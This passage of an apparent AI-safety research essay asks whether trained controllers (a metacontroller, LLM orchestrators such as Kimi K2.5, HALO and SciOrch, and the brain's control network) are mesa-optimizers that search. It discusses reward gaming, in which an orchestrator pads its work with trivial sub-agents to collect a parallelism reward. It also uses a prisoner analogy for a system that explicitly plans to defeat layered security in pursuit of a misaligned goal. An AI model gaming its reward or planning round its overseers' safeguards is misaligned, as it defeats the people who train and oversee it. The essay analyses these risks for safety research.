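The finished system has learned parts with different base objectives. The frozen model learned to predict actions and observations, the switching unit and decoder learned to help it predict, and only the policy learned from reward. The controller therefore has two differently trained parts, a policy that selects the code and a switching unit that sets how long the code is used. Anyone who asks whether a learned objective matches the base objective has to say which part they mean.

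The frozen model fits Demski's middle definition fairly well once it has a code. The code specifies a target, the model holds the information about the board, and together they determine the next move. Changing the code can redirect the ant without any retraining. Without a code, the model has no single target, because it learned to imitate experts with many different targets.

It is less clear whether the model searches for a route. Kobayashi and colleagues present their results as evidence that models trained to predict the next step can form plans, and compare them with the Sokoban studies. But their probes show which subgoal the model has inferred, not the route it has planned, and their experiments don't test whether it evaluates one route and rejects it for another. For the recordings, a conventional algorithm calculated the shortest paths for the grid-world experts, and the ant's expert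 received the direction of the shortest path as an extra input. The model could have learned to reproduce the results of those calculations, which would make it an amortised optimizer.

The controller does even worse on the test for search. Each environment has only one test task, so the correct order is always the same. The layout of the board affects how to reach each color but not which color comes next, which means the controller would gain nothing by comparing alternative orders. It could solve the whole grid-world task with five rules:

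| Situation | Next subgoal |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | A |
| Just finished A | B |
| Just finished B | C |
| Just finished C | D |
| Just finished D | A |

The task ends when the agent finishes B for the second time, so the controller doesn't need to count. This is Barnett's switch-case agent with a neural network in place of the if-statements. The policy may not have learned exactly these rules, but they are enough to earn every reward available in training.

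The method also gives the controller little to search with. Internal RL doesn't build an option model or train a critic to estimate future reward. It compares the reward from each run with the average for a batch of runs. The trial and error happens during training, when the base optimizer tries different sequences of codes and reinforces the ones that work. The trained controller is therefore best described, on current evidence, as a control-only architecture.

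We can't completely rule out search, because the policy reads the hidden state of a much larger model that also learned to predict observations. That model might look ahead, and the policy could use the result. But it would be odd for training to produce this when five rules are enough.

There is also no sign of a separate objective for the whole sequence. The researchers looked for subgoals in the frozen model, but they did not look inside the policy for a representation of the order. If the order exists only as a set of responses, no single number or code represents "complete this sequence", and a new order would require more training.

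The system's persistence is also divided between the frozen model and the controller. An ant whose code changes halfway through a run can turn around and head for the new color, so the frozen model corrects its course at least some of the time. The controller has no chance to recover from a mistake in the order, because stepping on the wrong color ends the run. It chooses codes that lead to reward only several subgoals later, but the five rules would also produce such choices.

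### An experiment that could reveal search

Related work in 2026 applied steering that varies over time to other kinds of model. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues against adding the same vector throughout a language model's reasoning, because a change that helps the model explore ideas may hinder it when it has to check them. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts neurons inside models that control robots, using either a learned controller or a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that uses feedback to correct errors, much as a thermostat does, and it doesn't compare plans.

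*Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a controller for long research tasks and reports a nearly deterministic relationship between a language model's internal state and the direction of steering. Both a control-only architecture and a controller that searched thoroughly would produce this pattern, because a thorough search would lead to the same choice given the same state.

A better test would make the best order depend on the board. Suppose the agent is in a corridor and can visit three colors in any order, but has only 22 steps. Red is 4 steps to its left, blue is 3 steps to its right, and green is 12 steps to its right. The most relevant orders are:

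| Order | Steps |
|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |
| Blue, red, green | 3 + 7 + 16 = 26 |
| Blue, green, red | 3 + 9 + 16 = 28 |

A controller with a stored order would fail as soon as the colors moved. One that always went to the nearest color would start with blue and run out of time. A successful controller has to start with red, which makes sense only given what comes later.

The researchers could then remove green. Starting with blue would now take 10 steps and starting with red would take 11, so a controller that compares whole orders should change its first choice, even though red and blue have not moved.

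Passing this test wouldn't prove that the controller searches, because training on thousands of corridors could teach it a good rule of thumb for both cases. The researchers would also need to look inside the controller, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they hid a wall from the Sokoban network. If they could find where the controller represents the length of each order, they could edit that representation to make the red-first order appear longer without changing the board. If the controller then started with blue, it would be choosing by comparison. The extra-time test, which gives the controller additional passes through its recurrent layer before its first choice, would be a useful second check.

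## Language models trained to direct other models

In the ant experiment, the metacontroller gave a frozen model its subgoal as a matrix of numbers. An orchestrator, the language-model controller mentioned earlier, writes the subgoal in words for another model, an agent or a tool. Its decisions are much easier to read than the metacontroller's matrices, although the words don't necessarily show how it reached those decisions.

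### What an orchestrator decides

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which sub-agent gets the work, how to communicate with it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. If someone asks for a table of the founders of 40 companies, the orchestrator might split the list into four groups, start a sub-agent for each, tell all four which columns to fill in, and merge their tables. It would then either send a sub-agent back for missing entries or return the result.

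In each of the systems below, training changes the orchestrator and leaves its modules frozen. Moonshot AI's Kimi Team gives the main reason in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name. Some sub-agents may do poor work when the final answer is right, or good work when it is wrong, so training every model on the final result would reward some bad work and penalize some good work. With the sub-agents frozen, the orchestrator can treat their answers like any other information from its environment. Guo, Xue and colleagues could not have trained the modules in *SciOrch* (2026) anyway, because those modules are 16 commercial models that the orchestrator uses for a fee.

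The decision to stop gets the least attention. Among 84 works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at it. In SciOrch, submitting an answer is one of the orchestrator's actions, so the reward for a correct answer trains it along with the others. *E³-Orch* trains the choice of plans directly and the choice to stop only indirectly. HALO, the planning system in *Training the Orchestrator*, uses a hand-written rule that ends the run once a validator accepts the plan. HALO's goal is therefore stated most clearly in the validator, which is outside the learned part of the system.

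Many commercial products also run several agents at once. Zhang notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding tools do this, but have not disclosed whether they trained their models to coordinate. Moonshot has published its training method, so K2.5 is a better example, even though it is no longer the company's newest model.

### Kimi K2.5 and its sub-agents

K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that runs 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so it contains routers of the kind described earlier, but the controller of interest here is the whole model. When it works as an orchestrator, it can create sub-agents as well as make ordinary tool calls. It decides how many sub-agents to create and what each should specialize in and do. Kimi's announcement gives limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. According to Zhang, the limits rose to 300 and 4,000 in K2.5's successor,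 K2.6.

During training, the sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved earlier in its training. Moonshot starts with small sub-agents to save computation and later switches to larger ones. Each sub-agent keeps its own working memory and sends the orchestrator only what is relevant, so it doesn't have to read everything that 100 sub-agents have read.

The reward for an attempt at a task has three parts:

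$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it because the orchestrator could otherwise settle into doing all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. This resembles the way learned options can collapse into one option that covers the whole task. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their assigned work. The last, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only the final result counts by the end.

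The tasks also push the orchestrator toward parallel work. Moonshot wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contain no instructions to create sub-agents.

To limit how long an attempt may take, Moonshot counts critical steps. An attempt consists of stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents, of which the $i$-th takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. Since the sub-agents in a group run at the same time, only the slowest one counts:

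$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

For example, suppose a task involves researching 12 companies at 5 steps each. The orchestrator also needs one step to create any sub-agents and one to write the answer:

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 61 | 61 |
| Four sub-agents with three companies each | 62 | 17 |
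| One sub-agent with nine companies, three with one each | 62 | 47 |
| Four sub-agents with three companies each, plus eight with one-step filler tasks | 70 | 17 |

An even split scores better on this measure than an uneven one. The eight filler tasks don't improve the score, but they don't worsen it either, because they finish long before the real work does.

### Padding with pseudo-parallel work

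Such filler is a real risk because $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it. The Kimi Team uses the term spurious parallelism for cases where the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully, and uses $r_{\text{finish}}$ to prevent it. This should work against impossible or abandoned assignments, but less obviously against trivial ones, since all eight filler tasks in the example would be completed. Reducing $\lambda_1$ to zero is a more reliable safeguard because it removes the reward for parallelism altogether. Even then, training would do little to stop an orchestrator that had already learned to pad its work, because filler adds nothing to the critical-step count.

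*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prompted ten models to act as orchestrators and gave them all the same choice of sub-agents. It measured how many sub-agents ran at once on average, and how much time this saved compared with doing the same work in sequence. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer than K2.5 and saved at least as much time as it did.

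This is what we would expect if K2.5 had kept a habit of padding, but there are other explanations. Gao and colleagues ran K2.5 in their own framework instead of Moonshot's and had no version of K2.5 without the parallel training for comparison. A large Qwen model also ran far more sub-agents at once than most of the other models, so a preference for many sub-agents may not come from Moonshot's reward.

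The framework may matter a great deal. On the benchmark's wide-search task, which resembles the work that Moonshot's training prompts emphasize, K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. In Moonshot's own tests, K2.5 does much better with sub-agents than without them:

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
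| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, sub-agents also reduced the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5. These comparisons show that sub-agents help K2.5, but they don't isolate the benefit of training the orchestrator, since an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents might also have beaten a single agent. SciOrch gives a better idea of what training adds, because its orchestrator was scored both before training (40.0%) and after the first of 12 rounds (45.2%).

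### Which modules trained orchestrators call

Orchestrators do learn to prefer some modules over others. The one in E³-Orch can call a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one. Its preferences changed during training, in different directions for different kinds of task:

| Benchmark | Calls to the cheap model, early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 59% | 75% |
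| GAIA (research questions) | 62% | 77% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 55% | 32% |

Removing the cost penalty from training raised the cost of the modules' output by 24–82%, while accuracy fell only slightly. The orchestrator therefore keeps costs down largely because its base objective penalizes them.

SciOrch's orchestrator answers science questions that often include figures. It has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it calls. At each step, it either sends part of the question to one model or submits an answer. Guo and colleagues wanted to use the large differences between models. On one of their two benchmarks, the best model answered 42% of questions correctly, but at least one of three models was right on 74%.

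They trained the orchestrator with a tree search. From the same point in a question, the search tries different next actions, follows each to a final answer, and records how often the answer is correct. If $Q(a)$ is that success rate for action $a$, training reinforces the action in proportion to

$$Q(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(a'),$$

where the sum covers the $n$ actions tried at that point. If sending a figure to one model leads to a correct answer three times out of four, and sending it to another leads to one once out of four, the two values are +0.25 and −0.25. The trained orchestrator runs without the tree. It produces one action at a time, much as Millidge's amortised optimizers reuse the results of earlier computation.

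The orchestrator averaged 55.2% over five runs on 240 test questions, compared with 52.9% for the best single model. In six of the nine scientific disciplines, counting a tie in earth science, the model it called most often was the one that scored highest on its own. This is limited evidence that the orchestrator learned each model's strengths, because the samples are small. Energy, for example, had only three test questions, and the orchestrator sent all of its calls for them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. An orchestrator that always called Gemini 3 Pro would have matched in three disciplines without learning anything about how the models differ.

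The three mismatches are also hard to interpret. In chemistry and materials science, for example, the orchestrator mostly called Gemini 3 Pro even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. Guo and colleagues point out that the best model for a whole question may not be the best at reading its figure. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the orchestrator had learned the wrong preference.

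### Frequent calls and real influence

*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a simpler controller. This controller is a small router attached to a frozen text encoder, so it selects language models but doesn't write instructions for them. It receives the first 30 tokens of every model's answer before it chooses. This gives it an advantage over the expert routers inside a mixture-of-experts model, which never run the experts they reject.

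With three models of about 8 billion parameters each, the system beat its best member on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.4% | 88.4% |

The GSM8K gain is doubtful. In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues removed one model and reported that accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 70.9%, which implies that the full system scored 73.2%, not the reported 94.0%. For the other two benchmarks, the same calculation is consistent with their reported scores.

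Their main interest was in whether the models that the router favors are the ones that matter. If $h_i$ is the router's internal representation of what model $i$ has written, and $P(E_i \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing that model for input $x$, they measured

$$I_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{h_i} \log P(E_i \mid x) \big\rVert.$$

A large value means that a slight change in what the model wrote would noticeably change its chance of being selected. Some of the most frequently chosen models had low values. In one example, the first model writes a complete and correct program, and the router then repeatedly calls a second model that only adds comments. Counting calls would make the second model look more important. The value measures influence on the router rather than answer quality, but removing the most influential model reduced accuracy by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

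Some of the router's choices also depended on superficial cues. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of a legal question until it no longer made sense, the router still confidently picked a specialist based on words such as "plaintiff", as a lookup table keyed to vocabulary would.

Call counts don't show whether an orchestrator searches. The simple rule "use the cheap model for mathematics and the strong one for household tasks" would roughly reproduce the E³-Orch averages, but so could an orchestrator that predicted and compared both models' results for every subtask.

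Changing the available modules is more informative. In E³-Orch, the orchestrator's prompt contains a short profile of each module, with its abilities, cost and tools. Adding a third module after training improved performance, while MasRouter, an earlier learned router, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points under the same kinds of change. The E³-Orch orchestrator therefore seems to use the profiles and not just memorized habits. The profiles are somewhat like the delivery robot's separate map, because updating them can change the orchestrator's choices without retraining. But the orchestrator could match a subtask to a suitable profile without predicting or comparing results.

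### A selector that outputs one number

HALO's learned selector is the closest of these systems to a lookup table. HALO has 21 modules, numbered 0 to 20, and the selector outputs only the number of the module it chooses. Each number is a single token, so the selector generates no text before choosing. Hand-written rules handle three easy cases: an empty starting point, a syntax error and a finished plan.

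The selector's training examples came from GPT-5-mini, a larger model doing the same job with only a prompt. The researchers expanded about 200 successful runs to about 5,000 by rewording the tasks and renaming objects. After further filtering, this gave 12,000 to 15,000 pairs of a situation $s$ and a module $a$. For each pair, training reduces

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This criterion rewards agreement with GPT-5-mini, even on calls that contributed nothing to the final plan. GPT-5-mini may have compared several modules before choosing one, but the selector learns only from that choice.

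Without comparing modules in writing, the trained selector matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate and came within three percentage points of a stronger prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash. The cost of choosing modules fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. The success rates support Barnett's claim that a switch-case controller can compete with one that searches, at least when its modules can do the searching.

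HALO's modules can search. One tries many arguments for a plan's actions and keeps the most promising. Another calls Fast Downward, a standard planning program, to fill gaps in a partial plan. The system also reruns its planner and validator after every module call. Search therefore happens throughout the run, in untrained parts of the system.

The selector is best described as a control-only architecture. Its training gives it no obvious reason to look ahead, and it can't use extra time to do so because it has to answer with its first token. We still can't rule out that it looks ahead within its single pass.

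### Plans compared in writing

Other orchestrators can write as much as they like before acting, which allows them to search in plain sight. Suppose a user asks for the 12-company table as quickly as possible, with at most five sub-agents. An orchestrator might write down three options:

1. Do everything alone, which takes 61 steps.
2. Create four sub-agents, which takes 17 critical steps.
3. Create twelve sub-agents, which takes 7 but breaks the user's limit.

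The orchestrator then picks the second plan. This is search under the 2019 definition, because it compares several candidate plans against a criterion. The objective is also explicit, because the user stated it in the prompt. If training produced the ability to make such comparisons, the orchestrator is literally a mesa-optimizer, though an unusual one because a user can rewrite its objective at any time. The criterion it applies might still differ from the one it received. For instance, if training rewarded it for creating sub-agents, it might treat "as quickly as possible" as a request for as many of them as the limit allows.

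Writing a single plan and correcting it later is control, not search, even when the plan is elaborate. E³-Orch's orchestrator produces one intermediate goal and one plan for reaching it, then revises its course once the results come in. Its plan can include subtasks that depend on one another and others that run in parallel. SciOrch's orchestrator similarly commits to one action at a time. The Kimi Team writes that K2.5's training enables it to reason about how many sub-agents a task needs and when to create them, but this describes a capability and doesn't establish how often K2.5 compares complete plans.

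Even a written comparison may not determine the choice. The orchestrator could settle on four sub-agents first and then write a comparison that supports the decision. One way to check would be to change the estimate for the second option from 17 steps to 70 and let the orchestrator continue from there. If it switched to working alone, the written estimate would be influencing the choice. If it created four sub-agents anyway, the comparison would have little influence on what it does.

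An orchestrator might also compare plans without writing them down. To test this, researchers could look in its hidden state for a prediction of a sub-agent's result before it makes the call, then alter that prediction and see whether the call changes. They would need to run the test before and after orchestration training, because a large language model may already have learned to plan before that training. The scores, costs and call counts for K2.5, E³-Orch and SciOrch don't show whether an orchestrator compares plans internally or whether orchestration training taught it to. Ghosh and colleagues' measurements are more relevant, but they show which text affects a router's choice, not whether the router predicts the result of that choice.

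### Orchestrator, module or whole system

A composite system can get a different verdict at each level:

| System | Orchestrator | Modules | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO, from *Training the Orchestrator* | Control-only, on current evidence | Some run hand-written searches | Searches for a plan that the validator accepts |
| *E³-Orch* | Writes one plan and revises it | Language models with tools; search possible | Steers toward an answer |
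| SciOrch, from Guo and colleagues | Picks one model at a time | Large language models; search possible | Steers toward an answer |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Can compare plans in writing; unclear how often it does | Language models with tools; search possible | Depends on how it divides the work |

HALO as a whole is an optimizer, since it generates and checks plans until one passes. But programmers wrote the loop, the planner and the test for success. Training only taught it how to choose which repair to try next. The whole system should therefore not be called a mesa-optimizer, because its search did not come from training.

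Running many sub-agents in parallel, as K2.5 does, amounts to a search when the system generates alternatives and selects among them. This happens if four sub-agents all try to answer the same hard question and the orchestrator keeps the best answer. If the four each research three companies instead, they produce parts of a single answer, and the orchestrator has no alternatives to choose from. Moonshot's training tasks include both broad searches over independent sources and problems that need several lines of reasoning, so K2.5 may well do both. How well it selects is less clear. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade the ten orchestrators they tested, and it generally gave lower marks for combining sub-agents' results than for dividing up the work or assigning it.

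K2.5's orchestrator and sub-agents are also much the same network, because the sub-agents run on versions of K2.5 itself. If K2.5 can search for a solution as a sub-agent, it presumably can as the orchestrator too. Hubinger and colleagues apply their definition to a trained network, so on their terms K2.5's ability to search would count in both roles. That doesn't establish whether K2.5 used the ability to assign a particular piece of work, which may vary from one task to the next.

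## The control network of the human brain

The human brain is the one natural mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimizer, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, or success at passing on genes. Evolution produced brains that are themselves goal-directed optimizers, so people can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. People can also do very badly on evolution's objective, for example by deciding not to have children.

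Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that wouldn't survive close scrutiny, but also, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of part of their paper, they add that human survival in the savanna seemed to benefit from mesa-optimization, whereas simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The brain is a proof only if people meet the 2019 definition, and Barnett argued that they clearly don't.

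### Whether people have an explicit objective

Barnett argued that the definition requires an explicit objective, while most human optimization is implicit. He thought that someone making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics eliminate most options before the person compares any. If heuristics narrow 1,000 possible actions down to four, for instance, they account for about 8 of the 10 bits of selection. Barnett also saw little reason to believe that the brain scores the remaining few against an explicit objective. He expected the description of people as optimizers to fail once we know how the brain makes particular decisions, even though it may seem to fit from the outside.

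One commenter replied that the comparisons may matter more than their small share of any one decision suggests, because they also train the heuristics. The commenter also asked why an objective stored in the connections between neurons shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if someone could extract it easily, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from the brain would be very difficult. This standard is weak because it depends partly on the observer's tools, so a better brain scanner could make an objective explicit without changing anything in the brain.

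Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people do sometimes optimize explicitly, for example when trying to get out of debt. Barnett had already accepted that someone would count as optimizing if they listed possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picked the one with the lowest cost. He was thinking of more typical activities, such as walking around, looking for food and talking to people.

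Byrnes then described three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment working on her escape. Carol reads, socializes and works, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends the remaining hour watching the guards, exploring the grounds and thinking hard about how to get out.

Bob's life is 96% like Carol's, but he is a very different security risk. Suppose the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, which has a probability of

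$$0.1^5 = 0.00001.$$

Bob can look for a way to make all five fail at once, so this calculation doesn't apply to him. Alice would probably find a good plan sooner, but Byrnes considers that a difference of degree. He concludes that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior.

Barnett wants a criterion that covers a person's behavior in general and that a researcher could read out of the brain, whereas Byrnes needs only a goal that the person has in mind while making a plan. The wording of the 2019 definition favors Byrnes, because it doesn't require a search to run all day or to control everything the system does. But Hubinger and colleagues also write about "the objective function stored in the human brain", as if there were only one, and Bob's hour of planning doesn't support the idea of a single objective.

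The disagreement matters for AI because neural networks may store their goals the way people do. One commenter on the 2019 paper expected this of systems that improve mainly by getting larger. The commenter expected systems that engineers assemble from parts with assigned roles to represent their objectives more explicitly.

### Two readings of the multiple-demand network

Mikulik observed that we don't have to infer human goals from behavior alone, since neuroscientists can study how goals work in the brain. Much of the relevant research concerns the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (Mione, Prins and colleagues, 2026) describes nine patches of cortex, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes.

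The control network could be a general problem solver that works out the answers itself. The neuroscientist John Duncan has developed a different account, in which the network divides a task into a series of "attentional episodes". In each episode, it brings together the information and operations needed for one small step, and more specialized regions do much of the processing. On this account, the network would be a controller, somewhat like an orchestrator that splits up a job for its sub-agents.

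These readings can overlap, because a controller might compare several ways of dividing a task before choosing one. Evidence that the network divides tasks therefore neither establishes nor rules out search.

### Damage to the network

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when learned knowledge is of little help. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients, each with damage to a limited part of the cortex. Damage to the frontal and parietal regions that are active during fluid intelligence tests predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

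Some language regions lie right beside these areas, so the loss might really have come from damage to language. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), tested this with the same 80 patients. They used brain scans of healthy people to map each system, with 63 people for the multiple-demand network and 220 for language. At each point $i$ in the brain, the map gives the share $p_i$ of healthy people whose scans showed activity there. If $\ell_i$ is 1 where a patient has damage and 0 elsewhere, and $v$ is the volume of one point, the damage to a system is

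$$D = v \sum_i \ell_i\, p_i.$$

The patients had not taken the tests before their injuries. Woolgar and colleagues therefore estimated each patient's earlier score from age and a measure of IQ before the injury, using a formula they had fitted to 33 healthy people. They then compared the estimate with the patient's current score on two sets of puzzles. They also measured verbal fluency by asking patients for as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, and adjusted the results for fluid intelligence:

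| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.304 | 0.171 (not significant) |
| Language system | 0.043 (not significant) | −0.275 |

Damage to each system was therefore associated with a different loss, a pattern that the overall amount of damage can't explain. But a correlation of −0.304 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The study also excluded people with obvious language impairments, so it may have missed some effects of severe language damage.

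A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. It found impaired performance only in patients with frontal damage, especially on the right. This fits a central role for the frontal part of the network, but is hard to reconcile with the 2010 finding that parietal damage also matters.

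Even if the whole network is essential, it could be either solving problems or routing them to specialists. Damage to a router would impair performance on many kinds of puzzle even if the specialists were intact, because problems reach every specialist through it. Similarly, HALO would presumably find fewer plans if its selector were damaged, even though its modules do the searching.

The network also does not seem to account for all organized behavior. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier evidence that loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties with several laboratory tests of control. This loss did not predict their difficulties with a task more like everyday life. Keeping a complex activity organized may therefore depend partly on other regions.

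### Knowing a rule without following it

Suppose a researcher asks someone to read out the letters on the left of a screen, and to switch to the right if a plus sign appears. The plus sign appears and the person keeps reading from the left, though afterwards they can explain exactly what it meant. Duncan and colleagues named this kind of failure goal neglect in 1996. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes it as characteristic of patients with major frontal lobe damage.

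Healthy people can also show goal neglect, particularly if they have low fluid intelligence. Experiments that Duncan's group published in 2008 suggested that neglect depends on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how demanding the task is at any moment (summarized in Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012).

*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that extra rules can cause errors even when people know those rules don't apply to the current block of trials. In its own experiment, only one rule applied at a time, but adding rules still impaired the performance of people with lower fluid intelligence. Their multiple-demand regions also responded less to events that called for a rule.

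A router could produce this pattern. As an illustration, suppose a controller gives the correct rule a score 3 points higher than each of the others, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that expert routers use for their gating weights. With $n$ rules, it picks the correct one with probability

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + n - 1}.$$

This is 95% with two rules, 83% with five and 69% with ten. The extra rules lower it only because they still compete, and the calculation involves no looking ahead. But a controller that searches could make the same mistake if it left the rule out when comparing its options, so we can't tell from goal neglect which kind of controller people have.

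In goal neglect, a person can report a goal but fails to act on it. The goal must be stored somewhere, since the person can report it. The brain may keep separate copies of a goal for reporting and for acting, or it may have one copy that sometimes fails to take effect. In either case, someone who found the stored rule and took it to be the person's goal would predict the wrong behavior. The Sokoban researchers faced a similar problem, which is why they edited the network's stored plans instead of only reading them.

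### Dividing a problem into parts

The best evidence for Duncan's reading comes from an experiment on matrix problems. In a simple matrix problem, the top row shows a figure and a changed version of it. The bottom row shows another figure, and the participant must work out what it becomes after the same change. When each figure has several features, one feature might stay the same while another flips over.

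*Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) used problems with three features, each trivial to solve alone. The features appeared either together in one matrix (the combined layout) or in three separate matrices with a single box for the complete answer (the separated layout). Participants drew the answer instead of choosing it from a list, so they could finish one feature before thinking about the next and had less need to remember partial answers. One version of the experiment had no time limit.

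Adults with low fluid intelligence still did poorly on the combined layout. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that their errors largely disappeared when the features were separate. Scores on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on a traditional intelligence test, according to *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), a summary by Duncan's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. These adults could evidently solve the parts but had trouble finding them or attending to one at a time.

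O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10:

| | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Features drawn correctly | 56% | 89% |
| Average time before starting to draw | 11.5 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| Times a child drew the wrong version of a feature, on average | 7.8 | 1.7 |

Among children, unlike adults, those with low fluid intelligence did not benefit more than others from the separated layout. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that children of this age may all find it hard to divide problems without help. Doing the separated problems first didn't improve performance on the combined ones in either children or adults. This could mean that practice with the parts doesn't teach people to find them, but the instructions for both layouts already told participants to take one feature at a time. The researchers also can't rule out that the combined layout places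 more demands on working memory.

Dividing a problem well can remove most of the need for search. If each of three features has two possible versions, there are $2^3 = 8$ complete answers, but someone who takes the features one at a time makes only three choices between two versions. With ten features, there are 1,024 complete answers but only ten such choices. A controller that reliably picked out the next feature could therefore make a hard problem easy without comparing complete answers.

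A router could do this if it recognized the parts. In these problems, each feature is a visible shape, so recognition may be enough. Other problems are harder to divide. A traveler could plan a trip day by day or city by city, and might have to think through both to learn which works better. The experiment shows how much the division matters, but not how people find it.

### Looking for goals and plans in the network

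To send a step to the correct place, a controller needs information about the current situation and rule. The multiple-demand network contains information about both. In *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, participants pressed one of four buttons according to the position of a shape and one of two rules they had memorized. Activity in the network differed between the rules and between nearby positions. Information about which side the shape was on appeared earlier, in visual areas. The paper also cites evidence that when people press the wrong button, the network contains the wrong information.

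However, the network may not represent a rule in the same form for every sense. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025) reports that these regions represent auditory and visual rules differently. The network may not be a single controller either. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) reports that three neighboring networks often responded when people were scanned during eight control tasks. One was significantly active in all eight, another in five and the third in four.

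Mione and colleagues looked for brain activity related to pursuing a goal. Participants moved through a maze with their eyes toward one of four possible goals, choosing between two open locations at each step. In a comparison task, they made similar eye movements but had no goal and only one open location at each step. All ten core regions of the multiple-demand network were more active during the maze task. Mione and colleagues propose that the network holds a model of the task, whose contents indicate the correct behavior for the current goal.

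If so, the network would contain something like the separate objective in Demski's middle definition. But a difference in activity doesn't show how people chose their steps. They could have compared how far each open location was from the goal, which would be a very shallow search, or followed rules such as "if the goal is up and to the left, go up or left". The maze revealed open locations only one step at a time, so people had little to gain from planning a whole route.

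Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, found that activity in these regions fell when people started a harder block of trials, although it rises while people carry out a hard task. If the network plans ahead, we might expect it to be especially active at the start. In one of the four scanning experiments, 24 people heard a series of letters and compared each letter with the previous one or, in the hard version, with the letter three places back. In another, 30 people compared the sizes of raised shapes by touch. In a fifth experiment, people's pupils narrowed when they prepared for a more demanding task, although mental effort usually widens them.

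Gezici and colleagues conclude that setting up a program for a whole task is a different kind of demand from carrying it out. This counts against the simplest version of the problem-solver reading, in which the network draws up a plan and then executes it. The network may still have a part in planning, because lower overall activity can still carry information. The participants also knew what each task involved before they started, so they had little to work out.

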